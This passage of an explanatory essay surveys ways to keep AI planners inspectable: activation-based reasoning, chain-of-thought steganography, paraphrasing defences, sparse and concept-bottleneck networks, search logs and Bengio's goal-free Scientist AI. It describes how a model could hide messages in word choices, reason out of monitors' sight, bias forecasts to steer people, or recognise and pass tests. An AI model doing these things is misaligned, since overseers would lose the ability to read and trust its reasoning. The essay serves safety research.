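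Some experimental models get around this limit by feeding the top layer's activations back into the bottom layer in place of a word. They can then reason at any length without writing anything. The attraction is easy to see from how much each channel can carry. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits,

while 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 64,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but a developer who insists on text is giving up a much wider channel. People who monitor a model that reasons in activations lose the written record of its intermediate steps, and they have to interpret those activations instead.

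Even when a model reasons in text, up to 80 layers of computation that the text doesn't show produce each token. Claude planned a rhyme in this computation before it wrote any of the line. A planner could likewise weigh the engineers' approval while it chooses a single word of step seven, and its chain of thought might not mention this.

Designers can make later steps depend more on the text by giving it to a fresh copy of the model that has none of the earlier activations. The loan model had this restriction and made its decision from the rewrite alone, but information about nationality still got through. Hidden messages don't need much room, since a memo with 20 places where either of two words would do could carry any of 2²⁰, or about a million, messages.

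Carlsmith suggests having another model paraphrase the text to destroy such codes, and checking that the agent's behaviour changes when someone edits its reasoning. Paraphrasing would scramble a code based on synonyms, but it might not have helped with the loans, because a good paraphrase of "very little disposable income" still sounds like a reason to refuse. MONA did better with the loans because it removed the reward for sending the message.

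Another option is to build the agent from models too weak to scheme. Carlsmith gives the example of a corporation made entirely of copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023. People could then worry less about what happens inside each copy, but they would need reason to think the model is too weak to scheme.

He doubts, however, that the most capable systems could think mainly in concepts people understand, and he expects open-agency systems to be significantly slower, more expensive or less capable. That may be acceptable if developers need such a system only occasionally, for instance to check the work of a more capable one.

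### Networks built to be readable

The opaque computation behind each token would matter less if people could read the network itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each part connects to only a few others and there are fewer paths to trace. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that they had found the part responsible.

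*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in some of these networks people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which they cannot do in ordinary networks.

The improvement is large, but a planner's circuit could still be too big to read. If an ordinary network used a million connections to choose a plan, a circuit 16 times smaller would have 62,500. The method also reduces capability, because a network with most of its weights at zero has to be larger to predict text as well as an ordinary one. The 2026 paper reports only that such models retain some ability to model language.

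One way to avoid this drawback, which the OpenAI researchers tried, is to keep the ordinary network as the planner and train a sparse one alongside it, with simple conversions between the two networks' activations. People could then study the sparse network, but their findings would apply to the planner only if the conversions preserved whatever determined the plan.

In a concept-bottleneck language model, training ties units in one layer to named concepts, and the later layers have to work from those units. A water planner might have units for the hospital's water pressure, the cost and the engineers' approval. The engineers could set the approval unit to zero and see whether step seven changed, without first finding where the network represents approval.

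The labels can still mislead, because a unit can carry information that its label doesn't describe. For example, training can make the network use the difference between a cost of 0.712 and 0.713 to pass on unlabelled information if doing so improves the score. A short list of concepts also limits what the planner can take into account. Designers can recover the lost ability by adding an unlabelled path around the bottleneck, but people would then have to interpret that path too.

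### What a chess engine's log leaves out

A third way to build a readable planner is to run the search in an ordinary program instead of inside the network. Many chess engines work like this. Suppose an engine is choosing between a knight move and a rook move, and its opponent has two sensible replies to each. A neural network scores the four resulting positions, with higher scores being better for the engine. The scores are +0.3 and +0.6 after the knight move, and +0.9 and −0.2 after the rook move. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lower score, so it values the knight move at +0.3 and the rook move at −0.2, and chooses the knight move.

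A log of this search shows which moves the engine compared and why it preferred one, and anyone can redo the comparison. It does not show why the network gave that position −0.2. The score may reflect a trapped piece or only a superficial resemblance to positions that are usually lost. In engines modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, a network also suggests which moves to examine, so the log does not show why the engine left out the others.

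Even so, the water company could use a log like this to find out which of its two planners it had. The program would specify the score it maximises, and the training records would show whether people had trained that score on the hospital's water supply or on the engineers' approval. But the company couldn't tell from the log whether the score accounted correctly for the old valve.

Explicit search works well for chess because the rules define every legal move and its result. For most plans, someone would have to list the possible actions and predict the result of each. A planner limited to that list is less flexible than a language model, which can propose any plan it can put into words.

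### A Scientist AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of planners that pursue goals. It would explain observations and answer questions but not act, and they intend it to be trustworthy and safe by design. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also serve as a guardrail against AI agents, for instance by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm.

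People could stop asking what such a system was trying to achieve with an answer only if they knew it had no goals. Suppose it gives the old valve a 70% chance of holding. A system without goals would give that figure because the evidence supports it, but one with a goal might give it to influence what the engineers do.

Training for accuracy alone does not always separate the two. Suppose a town council asks a system how likely the council is to approve a new reservoir, and its members tend to follow the forecast. They would then tend to approve the reservoir if the system said 90% and reject it if the system said 10%. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system gives. The developers could ask the system to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but they would then need to know that the network was computing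 that.

They could test this from outside by keeping the evidence about the valve the same and changing what the engineers say they will do with the answer. If the answer changes, something is wrong. An unchanged answer is evidence only about the cases they tried, and a system that recognises the tests could pass all of them.

Evidence from the system's activations would have to show that its representations of people's reactions don't influence its answer about the valve. Finding these representations wouldn't establish that the system has a goal, since it needs them to answer questions about councils. Researchers would have to steer against them and check that the answer about the valve stays the same. Training records can also help if they show that no reward ever depended on what people did with an answer. But as with MONA, the absence of a reward for scheming doesn't guarantee that the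 system won't scheme.

The Scientist AI's lack of goals would also protect people only while they used it to answer questions. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carry out that action and report the result. The person and the system together would then be an agent. Yudkowsky made much the same objection to Ngo's planner for hypothetical problems. Engineers would again need to know how the system found each action, even if it had answered every question honestly.
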